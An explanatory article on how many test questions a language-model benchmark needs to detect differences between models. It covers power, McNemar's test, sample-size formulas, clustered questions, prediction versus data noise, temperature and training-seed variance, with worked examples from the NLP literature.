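# Statistical power in benchmarks: how much test data it takes to tell language models apart

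## What does it mean for a benchmark to have enough statistical power?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers rank models by the share of questions they get right. Statistical power is the probability that such a comparison detects a real difference of a stated size. It depends heavily on the number of questions. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science that deals with human language) gave it little attention before about 2020.

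Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 81% on the same test of 1,000 questions. B got ten more questions right, which settles the comparison for anyone who cares only about those questions. Usually, though, people want to know which model does better on questions of that kind, and the 1,000 are then a sample from a much larger population of questions the benchmark could have included. Statistical power matters for claims about that larger population. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) defines a translation system's true quality in a domain as its quality on all possible sentences in that domain, which a test set only samples. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the questions in the set "benchmark accuracy"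 and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

### The terms

A different sample of 1,000 questions would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score, or score difference, and its true value. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.3 percentage points for 80% on 1,000 questions. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. With large samples, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so the interval for the 80% score runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

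To judge whether a gap is more than chance, researchers usually start from a null hypothesis, here that the two models are equally good. They compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A result counts as significant when its p-value is below the significance level, usually 5%, which is the probability researchers accept of declaring a difference when there is none.

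The significance level limits false positives, while power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. The usual target for power is 80%. Power depends on the size of the difference, so a test set with 95% power to detect a five-point gap has only about 11% power to detect a one-point gap. It is therefore often more convenient to quote the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a test set detects with the target power. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) notes that, under a normal distribution, 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. With a true effect of 1.96 standard errors, the average result would fall right at the significance threshold, and only about half of results would be significant. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises that share to 80%.

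A paired comparison looks at how two models did on each question, instead of comparing only their averages. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 81% on the same 1,000 questions. They might have disagreed on just ten questions, with B right every time, or on 100, with B right on 55 and A on 45. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. Ten tosses all fall the same way about once in 500 tries, while 100 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 about 37% of the time. So the two scores and the number of questions are not enough to settle which model is better.

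### What small samples do to significant results

Card, Henderson and colleagues, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), explain power with a simplified example in which 65% of a population prefers dialogue system B to system A. A researcher asks a sample of people which they prefer and tests whether the result differs significantly from an even split. With 100 raters, over 80% of such samples show a significant difference. With 25 raters, only about 30% do, and the other 70% miss B's advantage, even though it is large and real.

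The 30% of researchers who do find a significant preference for B all overstate it. With 25 raters, an exact test at the 5% level requires at least 18 of them (72%) to prefer B, which is more than the true figure of 65%. The average significant result is about 76%, or 26 points above an even split, when the true figure is only 15 points above. With 100 raters, the threshold drops to 61%, which is below the true figure, so most samples reach it and the average significant result is between 66% and 67%.

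Significant results in the wrong direction become common only when the true effect is smaller. If only 51% of people prefer B in the example, and there are still 25 raters, fewer than 5% of samples reach significance, which requires at least 18 raters to favour the same system. About 38% of those significant samples favour A, the wrong system, by at least 72% to 28%.

Gelman and Carlin call the two failures Type M errors, for magnitude, and Type S errors, for sign. Both are negligible at 80% power, because significant results then overstate the effect by only 12% on average and almost never reverse its sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and reversed signs when it is below about 10%. Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect. One of their examples is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which reported that the most attractive parents had daughters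 8 percentage points more often than others did. Earlier research on birth ratios made a true difference of even one point implausible. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from that study would have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way and would overstate the difference about eightfold. Benchmark comparisons often involve a similar number of data points and a true gap of one point or less.

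*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, an article in a psychology methods journal, argues that these measures help neither to design a study nor to interpret one, and that researchers would do better to test against a minimum effect instead of zero. That dispute is about which statistic to compute, and it doesn't affect the overstatement in the 25-rater example, which follows from the arithmetic.

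### Significance testing before 2020

NLP researchers had good significance tests well before they discussed power. In machine translation, the standard metric, BLEU, counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the usual formula for the standard error does not apply. Koehn, who worked on machine translation, proposed bootstrap resampling. The researcher draws a new set of sentences from the test set, of the same size and with replacement (some sentences come up twice, others not at all), scores both systems on it, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If one system wins on at least 95% of the redrawn sets, the researcher concludes that it is better. The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* shows why resampling is informative with a test of ten documents, on which one classifier gets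 seven right and the other five. The two classifiers tie on one redrawn set, and the weaker one wins on another.

Koehn then checked the method, in effect measuring its power, on systems whose true order he knew approximately from a test of 30,000 sentences. He split those sentences into 100 test sets of 300. Where the true gap was 2.0 BLEU points, 65 of the 100 sets gave a significant result, and all 65 favoured the better system. Where the gap was 0.5 points, only 13 results were significant, and one of them favoured the worse system. With sets of 3,000 sentences, the method detected the 0.5-point gap only 30% of the time.

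Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, tried the bootstrap on several more tasks. O'Connor's (2018) lecture slides, *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, reproduce their main results. In one experiment, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues treated a corpus of 24,000 English sentences as the entire population, drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it, and compared pairs of parsers, programs that work out grammatical structure. When the p-value was close to 0.05, the parser that won on the test set was also better on the whole corpus 92% of the time. But among 58 pairs of parsers with p-values near 0.05 on a section of *Wall Street Journal* text, the winner was also ahead on the other corpus in only 48% of cases, about what chance would give. A significant result supports a claim only about questions like those in the test, and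 adding more of the same questions does not extend the claim to other kinds.

A significance test does not show whether the test set was large enough. As Card and colleagues point out, a significant difference does not imply that the experiment had high power. A researcher with 25 raters and a lucky sample can get a p-value below 0.05, just as a researcher with 100 raters can. Card and colleagues also warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed result. In the preference example, a researcher who saw 18 of 25 raters choose B and took 72% as the true rate would calculate a power of 60%. That is twice the real figure, because the lucky sample that made the result significant also inflates the estimate of power. A non-significant result does not show that two models are equal either, since a small test set produces such results for most real differences. Researchers have to decide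 in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting and use it to set the number of questions.

### Bowman and Dahl's demand

Samuel Bowman of New York University and George Dahl of Google turned this into a requirement for the people who build benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, set out four criteria, and believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task then met them all:

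- Validity: a good score should imply that the model performs the task robustly within its domain.
- Reliable annotation: the reference answers should be correct and unambiguous.
- Statistical power: the test set should be able to detect any difference between two models that matters in practice.
- Social bias: the benchmark should reveal plausibly harmful biases and should not reward systems that have them.

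Bowman and Dahl were writing at a time when models had little room left to raise their scores on the leading tests. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the top scores were close to or above human performance on every task. For its successor, SuperGLUE, the organisers invited researchers to submit new tasks in 2019. They had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT, a language model from the previous year, already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowdworkers on them. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did poorly, but by 2021 models had effectively saturated those too. The same high-scoring systems still failed on simple cases that tested the same skills, so real improvement was possible, but Bowman and Dahl saw no guarantee that the benchmarks would detect it.

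This is partly a problem of power. A modest test set will show a gain of several points, which a model at 80% can still make. But a model at 98% has only two points left to gain, so any further improvement comes in fractions of a point. Bowman and Dahl compare a step from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes 5% of the remaining errors, but they estimate that detecting the smaller step takes about a hundred times as many test questions.

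They therefore say that datasets must become "much harder and/or much larger". Difficulty and size can partly stand in for each other because a question that both models answer correctly doesn't help tell them apart. If 950 of 1,000 questions are easy for every current system, only the other 50 can separate the systems, and the makers would have to write 20,000 questions of the same mix to get 1,000 useful ones. A test can therefore be of moderate size if it is hard for the models being compared, but it has to be far larger if it is full of easy questions. Since models keep improving, questions that are hard when written become easy within a few years.

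The trade-off holds only for reliable data, because a question with a wrong reference answer is hard for every good model but useless for ranking them. Bowman and Dahl also reject adversarial filtering, a popular shortcut in which a benchmark's makers keep only the questions that some existing model gets wrong. Such a test is sure to be hard at first, but a new model can do well on it by making different mistakes from the filtering model, without making fewer.

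The remaining way to increase power is to make the test larger, which costs money. Bowman and Dahl estimate the cost of 500,000 examples for a simple task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They allow a minute to write each example and 45 seconds for each label, with ten labels per example, and pay $15 an hour. Labelling takes 62,500 hours and costs $937,500, and writing adds about $125,000, for a total of over $1 million. They regard the timings as very optimistic. The estimate also leaves out platform fees and assumes that disagreement among annotators makes only a tenth of the examples unusable. Most of the money pays for repeated labels, which do more for reliable annotation than for power. With one label per example, the total would be about $220,000. In a talk with the same title, Bowman estimated more loosely that a test that stays useful above 98% accuracy can require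 100,000 examples or more and cost at least $1 million.

A well-funded field can afford such sums. Bowman and Dahl point to public estimates of over $10 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But they worry that investments on this scale will always be rare, and will go to the few languages and tasks that already attract most of the data and effort. They considered turning annotation into a game that people play for free, but found that such games take a lot of expert time to design and limit what data their makers can collect. They saw no clear way to avoid the expense where a large test set is necessary. They weigh it against the researchers' time and computing resources that are wasted when a field cannot measure its progress.

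## How many test questions does it take to detect a given difference?

The number of questions a benchmark needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on the disagreement rate, which is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. The standard significance test for right-or-wrong answers uses only those questions.

### McNemar's test and the sample-size formula

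The test is named after Quinn McNemar, an American psychologist, and dates from 1947. Suppose only model B is right on b questions and only model A is right on c. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96. The statistic is 10²/100 = 1 for the earlier example of 100 disagreements split 55 to 45, and 10²/10 = 10 for ten disagreements where B is right every time.

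The threshold of 3.84 relies on a normal approximation. An exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities instead. However, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the usual exact version has considerably less power than the approximate one.

A sample-size formula follows in a few steps. Score each question +1 if only B gets it right, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, δ. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions, each score has a variance of d − δ², which is close to d when the difference is small. The standard error of the difference is then about √(d/n). Since 80% power at the 5% level requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(d/n). Solving for n gives:

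n = 7.85 × d / δ²

The constant is the square of 2.8, or (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated before rounding.

Detecting half the difference takes four times as many questions, but halving the disagreement rate halves the number needed. A smaller gain can therefore be better evidence than a larger one if it comes with fewer disagreements. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, adding evidence to a model's input changed the outcome on 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A 3.0-point gain from that method was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, which changed many more outcomes.

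A stricter significance level raises the multiplier. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, uses the 1% level, which raises it from 2.8 to 3.42. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of its 322 items, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, too few to detect even a 30-point gap between systems that disagree on a quarter of them, and *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

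### Estimating the disagreement rate

Researchers can't know the disagreement rate for certain before running both models, so Card and colleagues recommend explicitly assuming a rate and simulating the experiment. In their worked example, a researcher expects a new model to be two points better than the old one and to agree with it on 90% of questions. The new model alone is then right on 6% of questions and the old one alone on 4%. The simulation draws thousands of 500-question test sets with these probabilities and runs McNemar's test on each. The power is the share of test sets that give a significant result in the right direction, which is only about 25% here. The significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average.

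With 2,000 questions, the simulated power is nearly 80%, which fits the formula's estimate of about 1,960. The original 500 questions would be enough if the new model were four points better, or if the two models agreed on 97.5% of questions. Simulation takes more work than the formula, but it works for metrics that have no simple formula.

For realistic assumptions, Card and colleagues turned to leaderboards. They collected the test-set predictions of ten high-scoring models on GLUE, compared them in pairs, and fitted a line to the results:

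agreement = 0.414 + 0.582 × (accuracy of the weaker model) − 0.466 × (difference in accuracy)

The line accounts for 97% of the variation among 270 comparisons. Most of the models had high accuracy, so the line is less certain for weaker models.

Card and colleagues also obtained agreement rates for 144 submissions to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Agreement on the public validation questions correlated almost perfectly with agreement on the hidden test questions, so a researcher can use the validation rate to plan a comparison on the test questions. On the validation data, 19 submissions led the model they were meant to beat by enough to give 80% power, and 14 of them (74%) then showed a significant improvement on the test data.

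Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a simpler rule for current language models, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models of similar accuracy p each answer every question once, the variance of their difference on a question is about p(1 − p), which can replace d in the formula. A single model's score on a question also has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's accuracy, which anyone can calculate from a published result.

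At 80% accuracy, the variance is 0.16. The minimum detectable effect is then about 11 points with 100 questions, 5 points with 500, 3.5 points with 1,000 and 1.1 points with 10,000. Averaging several answers per question can reduce these figures.

Wang explains the rule by how question difficulty varies. If each of two similar models has a probability u of answering a question correctly, they disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u). This is one half when u is one half, and close to zero when the question is very easy or very hard. On most benchmarks Wang examined, many questions are very easy or very hard, so the average probability of disagreement is close to p(1 − p). The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because their answers are then almost independent. It also fails for some closely related systems, such as two that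 share a model's outputs and differ only in a fixed filter.

If the errors of two models were independent, the variance would be 2p(1 − p), so on Wang's rule a paired comparison needs half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction, by a median factor of 2.15, in 40 comparisons from an older public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that adjusts for the correlation between two models but counts the variance of only one. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 questions when 1,028 are needed.

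A common recommendation, from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), is that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. The number comes from a hypothetical example with a three-point difference and a variance of 1/9, for which the formula gives 969. The example assumes fractional scores with no randomness in the answers. For right-or-wrong answers at 80% accuracy, Wang's rule gives about 1,400 questions for the same difference.

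### Bowman and Dahl's two cases

Bowman and Dahl say it takes a few thousand examples to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. They cite Card and colleagues for this figure and for the hundredfold increase at 98%, but don't show the calculation. The table applies the formula to both improvements under several assumptions about disagreement.

| Assumed disagreement | Questions for 80% to 81% | Questions for 98% to 98.1% | Ratio |
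|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% at both levels | 3,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| Proportional to the error rate: 3.8%, then 0.38% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| Independent errors: 31%, then 3.8% | 24,600 | 300,000 | 12 |
| Card and colleagues' line for GLUE: 12.5%, then 1.6% | 9,800 | 126,000 | 13 |
| Wang's rule: 16%, then 2.0% | 12,600 | 154,000 | 12 |

The hundredfold increase comes only from the difference, which is ten times smaller and is squared in the formula. But two models can disagree on a question only if one of them is wrong, so disagreement must become rarer as models approach 100%. Models at 98% and 98.1% can disagree on at most 3.9% of questions. A hundredfold increase requires assuming that models at 80% also disagree that rarely, although they make ten times as many errors. Every assumption in the table that lets disagreement fall with accuracy gives an increase of between 10 and 13 times.

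Bowman and Dahl's "few thousand" also looks too low. On Card and colleagues' line, a disagreement rate of 3.8% is typical of models at about 95% accuracy, not 80%. Their line for SQuAD 2.0 gives about 8,200 questions for the step from 80% to 81%, close to the GLUE figure. (The SQuAD 2.0 line can't be used at 98%, where it predicts agreement of more than 100%.) So detecting a one-point gain at 80% probably takes around 10,000 questions.

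Their conclusion about very accurate models is better supported. The estimates of 126,000 and 154,000 questions are lower than the several hundred thousand that their figures imply, but both are consistent with Bowman's looser estimate of 100,000 or more.

### What the test sets of 2020 could detect

Card and colleagues used their agreement estimates to calculate the minimum detectable effect against the best system of May 2020, for SQuAD 2.0 and for each GLUE task scored by accuracy. They compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result or, for SQuAD, in leaderboard entries. Gains shrink as accuracy rises, so in an appendix they also predicted the next gain from the trend.

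| Test set | Questions | Best accuracy | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed gain (points) | Predicted next gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 | −1.17 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE (inference) | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
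| MNLI, matched (inference) | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| MNLI, mismatched (inference) | 9,847 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 8,862 | 90.7% | 0.56 | 2.23 | 0.53 |

WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 were too small to reliably detect the gains researchers typically claimed. On WNLI, a new model would have needed a true accuracy of almost 100% to give the comparison 80% power. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them. QQP, with almost 400,000 questions, could detect a gain one third as large as the average claimed gain.

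The average claimed gains include large early ones, such as BERT's, so they make the bigger test sets look better at detecting new gains than they are. The predicted next gain was below the minimum detectable effect on every test set except QNLI, including QQP, where it fell slightly short. The predictions are rough, as the negative figure for WNLI shows, but they support Bowman and Dahl's worry about progress near the top of the scale.

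Many past claims also came from comparisons with too little power. Card and colleagues found 57 claims of a new best result in 14 GLUE papers, most of which reported no significance test. They predicted the gain and the agreement for each claim from the other comparisons, to avoid calculating a claim's power from its own result. By these estimates, 46% of the claims came from comparisons with at least 80% power, and about 51% would have been significant.

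Card and colleagues used simulation to estimate power for machine translation, because BLEU is not an average over sentences. The significance test swaps the two systems' translations for a random subset of sentences, thousands of times, and checks how often the resulting BLEU gap is as large as the real one. They noticed that the effect of swapping several sentences together nearly equals the sum of the effects of swapping each one alone, so they could generate artificial test sets by drawing an effect for each sentence. With settings taken from four pairs of English–German systems, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point.

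Experiments using human ratings had even less power. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a major NLP conference, and found that the most common design had three people rate each of 100 texts. With typical variation between raters and texts, that design has adequate power only if the systems differ by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 texts required at least ten raters per text. Only 24% of the 97 experiments they examined reported a significance test.

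As systems improve, their texts differ less, so it takes more ratings to tell them apart. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices for generated text, cites a 2021 calculation by Wei and Jia that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation would take 10,000 judgments, even with perfect annotators.

### Questions that share a source

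The formula assumes that questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information about its ability than ten questions about ten passages. Statisticians call a group of related questions a cluster.

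Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The squared clustered standard error is the ordinary squared standard error plus a correction. To calculate the correction, the researcher takes every pair of questions in the same cluster, multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average, sums the products (counting each pair in both orders), and divides by the square of the number of questions. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the standard error hardly changes. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

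Miller measured the effect of clustering on the standard errors of Anthropic's models' scores. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the naive standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, or 3.05 times as large. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, DROP's questions gave as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones (9,622/3.05²). MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the ratio was 1.10.

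A simpler approximation for planning uses the design effect, a measure from survey research that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes. For clusters of m questions, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Multiplying the result of the sample-size formula by this factor gives the number of questions needed with clustering.

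ρ differs greatly between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, and found a ρ of about 0.74. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, and its median ρ across submitted systems was only 0.034. But with an average of about 42 tasks per repository, even that small ρ more than doubles the variance of a score meant to hold for other repositories.

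These figures are for a single model's score. To compare two models, researchers should apply the clustered formula to the difference between their scores on each question. A passage that is equally hard for both models lowers both scores without changing the difference, so clustering may matter less in a comparison than in either score alone.

Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are few clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that they give poor intervals on small test sets. Qiu tried the equivalent bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters. With ten templates, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With tasks from a single repository, they never did, because every resample was identical. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark. Qiu tested this on samples of 40 SWE-bench tasks from two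 or more repositories. The public results of ten systems predicted, to within 3%, how much the choice of repositories would change the typical spread of scores for 119 other systems.

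## Which noise remains when the test set grows, and what else reduces it?

Writing more questions is expensive, but part of the noise in a score can be reduced without them. Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. This variation is called prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the test set, and it would remain even if the model gave the same answer every time.

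### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model has a probability u of answering a particular question correctly, and u differs between questions. The data variance is the variance of u across questions. The prediction variance is the average of u(1 − u), which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. With n independent questions and K answers to each, the standard error of the score is:

√((data variance + prediction variance / K) / n)

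More questions reduce both kinds of noise, while more answers per question reduce only prediction noise. Researchers have to average the K answers to each question before computing the standard error, because answers to the same question form a cluster.

Miller gives the example of a model whose u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

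In a paired comparison, the data variance is the variance of the difference between the two models' probabilities on each question, and the prediction variances of both models are added to it. Miller works through a case with 198 questions, a data variance of 1/9 and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 7.5 points, about what tripling the number of questions would do. Even unlimited answers would leave it at about 6.6 points. (Miller derives the 1/9 from evenly spread probabilities with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions actually give 1/12, which lowers the three figures to 12.9, 6.8 and 5.7 points.)

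Repeated answers make sense mainly when new questions are hard to get. Having each model answer 1,980 different questions once would take about the same computing time as having it answer 198 questions ten times each, and on Miller's figures it would bring the minimum detectable effect down to 4.2 points.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against trying to remove prediction noise by setting the temperature to zero, where the model always picks the most probable word, because this can turn that noise into data noise. Take a true-or-false test on which the model's u is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every u above one half becomes 1 and every u below one half becomes 0. The variance of a single answer stays at 1/4, but all of it is now data variance, whereas at the normal temperature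 two thirds of it was prediction variance, which repeated answers could have removed.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If u is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model's expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang observed that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

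For multiple-choice questions, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option. This removes prediction noise without repeated sampling, but it doesn't work when the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

### How large each kind of noise is

Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the data noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Prediction noise does not cancel, because it is independent between models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

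Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining them lowers it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold.

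Wang's other example uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. Run B scored higher than run A throughout training, but an unpaired analysis could not separate them. A paired analysis with one answer per task put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) raised it to 3.5. Data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise in this comparison, so averaging 36 answers per task would allow detection of effects about a quarter as large. Getting the same improvement by adding tasks alone would take about 18 times as many tasks.

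A chart of scores during training can mislead when data noise is the larger component, because every point comes from the same questions. Two deterministic models that score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions would produce perfectly steady lines, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

Wang also warns against estimating prediction noise from the spread of a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on how results for each question varied across runs was about 500 times less variable than one based on the five total scores. Evaluators therefore need to keep the results for every question.

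### Differences between runs of reasoning systems

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much results vary between repeated runs of the same setup. It tested ten reasoning strategies, such as taking a vote among several answers or searching through a tree of partial solutions, and separately tested twelve models. Each ran 30 times on six tasks. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 95%.

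Lowering the temperature did not solve this problem either. Runs at temperature zero varied about as much as runs at 0.7, and sometimes more. Most companies that offer models over the internet do not guarantee identical output for identical input, even at temperature zero.

Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variance in question-level results by source. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1%, while about a quarter remained unexplained after accounting for task, system, question and run. This suggests that runs differ mostly because results on individual questions vary by chance, and both more questions and more repeats reduce this variation.

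### Which noise counts

Data noise matters for claims about what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy, but not for claims about benchmark accuracy. Wang gives a driving theory exam with published questions as an example of a test where only benchmark accuracy matters. Enough repeated answers to the same questions will give benchmark accuracy to any desired precision, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain as long as the number of questions is limited.

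Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error includes data noise, so it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

They recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, it assumes that

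ln(u / (1 − u)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

and treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. The researcher fits the abilities and the spread of difficulties to all the answers at once. A model's generalized accuracy is then its average u over the whole distribution of difficulties, including questions that nobody has written. On GPQA-Diamond this gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution, which researchers can check only in part.

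The method also shows whether a benchmark needs more questions or more repeated answers to each question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one, the models answer questions about small tables of data, and in the other they judge whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their success varied more between questions. Repeated answers would therefore help more on the logic task.

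### Training seeds

Training also involves chance. Random numbers set a network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so the same recipe produces a different model each time. This variation matters when researchers compare training methods or datasets rather than two finished models, because a different seed (the number that starts the random sequence) might have reversed the result. A larger test set gives a more precise measurement of the two models that were trained, but no information about the models that other seeds would have produced.

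Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, retrained two systems for finding names in text. The developers of the first had reported a score of 91.21%, against 90.94% for the second, and had claimed a significant improvement. Over 86 random seeds, the first scored between 89.99% and 91.00%, with a median of 90.64%. The second had a median of 90.81% over 41 seeds.

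Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in scores. The best run on RTE scored about seven points higher than published results for the same model, although some of that gain was probably luck, since the validation set had only 277 examples. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of training settings also markedly affected results, and that running enough trials to cover all these sources of variation takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

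Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten larger models, each with seven billion parameters, that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. Across 13 benchmarks, they concluded that the variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% confidence interval of a single score. But they compared one standard deviation between seeds with 1.96 standard errors of a single score. The table puts both in the same units for seven of the benchmarks.

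| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score (points) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The standard deviation of scores across seeds was larger than the standard error on five of the 13 benchmarks, including three in the table. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 0.80 points. Two methods trained once each would therefore have to differ by about 3.2 points for 80% power, even if we only cared about performance on those particular questions. Five training runs per method would reduce this to about 1.4 points.

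Few developers can afford to train a large model five times. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate seed noise without repeated training. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and tested checkpoints throughout training. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between seeds (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). The fluctuation late in a single run therefore gives a rough idea of seed noise.

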